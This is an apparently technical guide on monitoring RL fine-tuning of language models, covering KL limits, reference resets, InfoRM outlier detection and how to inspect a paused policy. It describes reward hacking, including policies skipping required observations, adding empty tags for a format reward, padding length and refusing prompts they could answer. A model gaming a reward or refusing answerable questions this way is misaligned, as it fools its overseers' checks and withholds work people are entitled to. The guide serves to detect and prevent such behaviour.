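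A reward model stays reliable over a wider range of KL when it learns from more comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that started from the same supervised model still had positive gold scores at high KL. The same KL therefore accompanied a bad policy in the first round and an acceptable one in the fourth.

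Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would make the reward drop. Their method, gradient regularisation, ignores distance from the reference and penalises large gradients during training, which steers the policy towards flatter peaks. Their largest instruction-following model, trained this way without a KL penalty, won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% for the run with a KL penalty.

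### Reasoning runs without a KL penalty

The strongest case against limiting KL to the reference comes from models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that such a model can move far from its starting distribution, so the restriction is unnecessary. The recipe allows responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and at 0.02 nats per token, a response that long would have a KL of about 410 nats. A limit calibrated on short chat answers would stop such a run almost immediately.

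With this recipe, Qwen2.5-32B went from almost 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model in twice as many steps. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The paper lists how much each technique added to a baseline of 30%, but does not include removing the penalty. The result is good evidence that a run can succeed without a KL penalty, but weaker evidence that a penalty would have made it worse.

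The OLMo-2-7B run that Lambert shows also had no penalty and a program-checked reward. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL rose and then fluctuated, which he calls "a healthy shape". He also reports that in TMax, the recipe for terminal agents, the more serious problem was drift between the policy and the version that generated its training data. Instability increased once a task took more than 10 turns, and was absent below five. A limit on KL to the reference is not designed to detect that kind of drift.

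Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, reported the opposite. They trained Qwen2-VL, a model that can process video, to answer questions such as how far apart two objects in a room are. Training collapsed easily without a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this, although they suggest that the nature of the task may be the reason.

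It is surprising that such a small coefficient mattered, since a KL of 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.01 points. One possible explanation is that when all 14 of a failing policy's responses to a question get the same reward, the reward gives GRPO no gradient, and only the penalty still changes the weights. Even a weak penalty could then pull the policy back. The paper does not test this.

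Ackermann and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they trained the same models on the same school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. A program checked the answers in one set of runs, and a small language model judged them in the other.

| Reward | Policy size | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
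| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference when a program supplied the reward, but it prevented the larger model's collapse when the judge did. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one returns the same result however unusual the rest of the response is, whereas a learned judge can become less accurate as responses differ more from those it was trained on. The success of *DAPO* is therefore not a good reason to drop a KL limit when using a learned reward. The same applies when a team adds a learned style score to a program's check of the answer, because the policy can still exploit the learned part.

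Drift can also be harmful when a program checks the rewards. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics without any regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The change is small, but the average reward would not have shown it.

The policy can also lose skills that the program never tests. Lambert cites a 2026 experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the KL on the new task's prompts, averaged over the original model's responses, explained 96% of the variation in how much a model forgot. In that setting, KL predicted forgetting with little computation, but it doesn't measure whether the new skill is worth the loss. For a program-checked run, a sensible compromise is to drop the penalty if it slows learning, but keep a KL threshold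 and test older skills when the policy crosses it.

### When KL hardly moves

A very low KL can also be a warning sign. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a 1.4-billion-parameter looped language model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. Only one of the six configurations they tried clearly improved the model.

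In the successful run, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 35.3% to 47.3% in 140 steps. The KL to the reference rose from an average of 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. A second run, on harder problems, ended with a KL of 0.003 and no measurable gain. The starting model in that run already solved about 77% of its practice attempts, so many groups of responses contained only correct answers and gave it nothing to learn from. The other four runs used a learning rate ten times lower, and their KL stayed near 0.0002. The paper gives no unit for these KL values, so they can only be compared with each other.

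A team can compare a run's KL with that of earlier successful runs after the same number of steps. If it is still far lower, someone should check the learning rate and how often responses to the same prompt receive different rewards. This can keep the team from spending more compute on a run that isn't learning.

### Resetting the reference

When the reference model is reset to the current policy, the logged KL drops to zero, although the policy hasn't changed. If a run has three stages and each ends 10 nats from its own reference, the logged KL never exceeds 10 nats.

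The KL from the original model can be much larger than the logged KL. If all three stages move the policy in the same direction, it moves three times as far as in one stage. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the total is about 90 nats. If the stages move in unrelated directions, the total is about 30 nats. A 12-nat tripwire on the logged KL would not fire in either case.

Resets can still be worthwhile. Ackermann and colleagues compared them with a fixed reference on two tasks, using a KL penalty in both cases. The figures are win rates against reference responses.

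| Task | Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summarisation | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% |
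| Following instructions | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% |

The gains were large for three of the four summarisation models, but there was no consistent gain on instructions. The researchers think resets work by leading the policy to flatter peaks. In the summarisation run they examined closely, the reward rose quickly after each reset and then levelled off. The gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses only after the reward had levelled off. The researchers therefore recommend continuing to train after the reward stops rising, and only then resetting.

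Wolf and colleagues tested a different kind of reset, returning the policy itself to the original supervised model at the start of each round. This was their most robust option. When they continued from the previous round's policy, each round began at a high KL from the original model because drift had accumulated. The average gold score in those runs did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though each round had a new reward model. They also tried starting from a blend of the previous policy's weights before and after training. Results improved steadily from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely could not recover.

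The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001, and some of their policies had overoptimised before the next round began. Ackermann and colleagues used penalties strong enough to keep the policy in better condition before each reset. A cautious team would therefore reset the reference only to a checkpoint that an independent judge has approved.

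A run that updates its reference model should log both the KL to the current reference, which the penalty uses, and the KL to the original model, which the tripwire and hard stop use. The judge should keep comparing checkpoints with the original model as well as the current reference, because a policy can slightly beat each new reference while gradually losing an older skill.

### Inspecting the paused policy

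Once the team has ruled out a measurement error, the reviewer needs at least three saved models: the original policy, the last approved checkpoint and the current one. A checkpoint saved between the last two helps show when a problem began.

An independent judge then compares the current policy's responses with those of the last approved checkpoint on held-out prompts, to test whether the latest stretch of training helped. With 400 comparisons, the 95% interval for a win rate near 50% is about ±5 percentage points. If the result is 52%, the reviewer can't tell whether the policy improved, but can rule out a large decline. The same comparison with the original policy shows whether the whole run has been worthwhile.

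An average can hide a growing group of bad responses. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL, even in later rounds when the averages were much closer. The reviewer should therefore check the worst-judged responses and the results for each category of prompt.

The next step is to read responses, including:

- 50 chosen at random
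- the 20 with the highest proxy reward
- the 20 with the highest log ratio between policy and reference
- the 20 on which the proxy and the judge disagree most

A random sample of 50 responses has a 92% chance of including at least one response with a habit that affects 5% of all responses, but only a 39% chance if the habit affects 1%. The other groups make rarer habits easier to find. It helps to read each response beside the original policy's answer to the same prompt, without knowing which is which.

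Some exploits are obvious from reading the responses, even when the training curves look good. Liao and colleagues rewarded their video model for writing its observations between a pair of tags before answering. Some responses left out the observations and still received the full format reward. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes added extra empty tags. Both problems occurred with the KL penalty on.

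Response length should be checked separately. In a later run on a larger looped model, Marchenko and colleagues saw the average length grow from about 500 to 3,000 tokens while the reward rose. By step 120 the average length had reached 6,500 tokens, and three quarters of the responses hit the length cap. The average reward then fell from 0.69 to 0.23. But long responses aren't always a bad sign. In another of their runs, which had a shorter cap, accuracy on held-out mathematics was still rising at the last step, while 27% of responses were being cut off. The judge should compare some pairs of similar length to show whether the extra text helps.

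Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in the first runs and that some groups of responses became almost identical. It also reports an unhealthy rise in entropy, which it links to very long responses containing gibberish and repeated words. A reviewer should therefore investigate a large change in either direction. Sampling eight responses to each of a few dozen prompts is an easy way to see whether responses to the same prompt still differ.

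Refusals are easy to count, and they are most informative on prompts that the original policy answered correctly. If refusals rise on those prompts, the trained policy is refusing questions it could answer. The reviewer should also test a few skills outside the training task, since forgetting tends to grow with KL.

If the judge prefers the current policy and the other checks reveal no problems, the run can resume with a higher tripwire. If quality has stopped improving or begun to fall, the team should go back to the best earlier checkpoint. If the samples show the policy exploiting the reward, the team also has to correct the reward.

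Before training on a corrected reward, the team can score the saved exploits and some good responses with it. If the exploits still score higher, the correction has failed. This test would not have caught the extra empty tags, because the model began producing them only after the reward changed. The team should therefore read samples again soon after training resumes.

A serious problem in the samples should outweigh a good judge score, because the judge may make the same mistake as the reward model.

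### Other signals for stopping

Some researchers have looked for measurements that track reward hacking more directly than KL does. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model that learns to keep only the information it needs to predict preferences. InfoRM represents each response as a vector. A detector measures how far each new response's vector is from the average for the supervised model's responses, giving more weight to deviations in directions where those responses vary little. It counts a response as an outlier if a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and it uses the share of outliers in a sample as the warning signal.

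GPT-4 labeled hacked responses by checking for known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. Across four language models, the hacked responses were consistently outliers and the normal ones were not. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as hacking began.

If the detector works as designed, it flags about 1% of ordinary responses as outliers, or between two and three in a sample of 256. Ten or more would occur by chance about once in 3,000 such samples, so a team could test ten as a limit in a pilot. The detector needs a reward model of the InfoRM type, because outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to hacking. InfoRM can still monitor a run that uses a different reward model. But like KL, the detector measures distance from the starting model's responses, so it might also flag a useful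 new kind of answer. The evidence that it detects hacking also covers only patterns that GPT-4 was told to look for.

Miao and colleagues propose the outlier share as a signal for early stopping, and also use the same distance as a training penalty. They compared this penalty with a KL penalty on four language models, using InfoRM as the reward model for both. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the distance penalty in 51% to 62% of comparisons and the KL-penalised one in 13% to 17%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts the gap was much smaller, at 30% to 33% against 24% to 28%. Distance in InfoRM's representation therefore seems more closely related to quality than KL is. This is only indirect evidence for a stopping rule, which ends training rather than shaping the policy throughout it.

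The number of unsupported tokens per response is another possible signal. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports that this number rose sharply in its experiments when overoptimisation began under ordinary training methods. To count these tokens, a team would need a model that predicts the tokens in the reward model's training responses, which is a modest addition if the team is already training the reward model.

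The same experiments give a reason to be careful with a limit on the proxy reward. One method held the proxy reward near the level at which earlier runs began to overoptimise, but the gold reward kept changing. The researchers concluded that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show when overoptimisation starts.

Logging the size of the gradient adds almost no overhead. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy against a language-model judge without regularisation, the gradient grew as true accuracy began to fall. But it also jumped after each reference reset, when nothing was wrong, and in the looped-model runs, the run that learned had the larger gradient, so a fixed limit would be hard to choose. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a policy could settle on a flat peak where the proxy reward is wrong, in which case a small gradient would be misleading.

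Like a KL limit, all of these signals need a pilot run. They are easiest to use as extra reasons to pause for an inspection, since a team that waits for several signals to agree may act too late.

### Choosing an action

In the table, KL is measured from the original model, and the judge compares the current policy with the last approved checkpoint. The third row matches Verma's example, in which reward rises while accuracy falls.

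| KL | Proxy reward | Judge score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the tripwire | Rising | Rising | Resume with a higher tripwire if the samples look sound |
| Above the tripwire | Rising | Flat | Keep the earlier checkpoint; resume only for a short trial |
| Above the tripwire | Rising | Falling | Return to the best checkpoint and change the reward |
| Above the tripwire | Falling | Falling | Return to the last approved checkpoint; look for a bug or too high a learning rate |
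| Below the tripwire | Rising | Falling | Pause anyway and look for an exploit that adds little KL |
| Near zero | Flat | Flat | Check the learning rate and whether rewards differ within each group |
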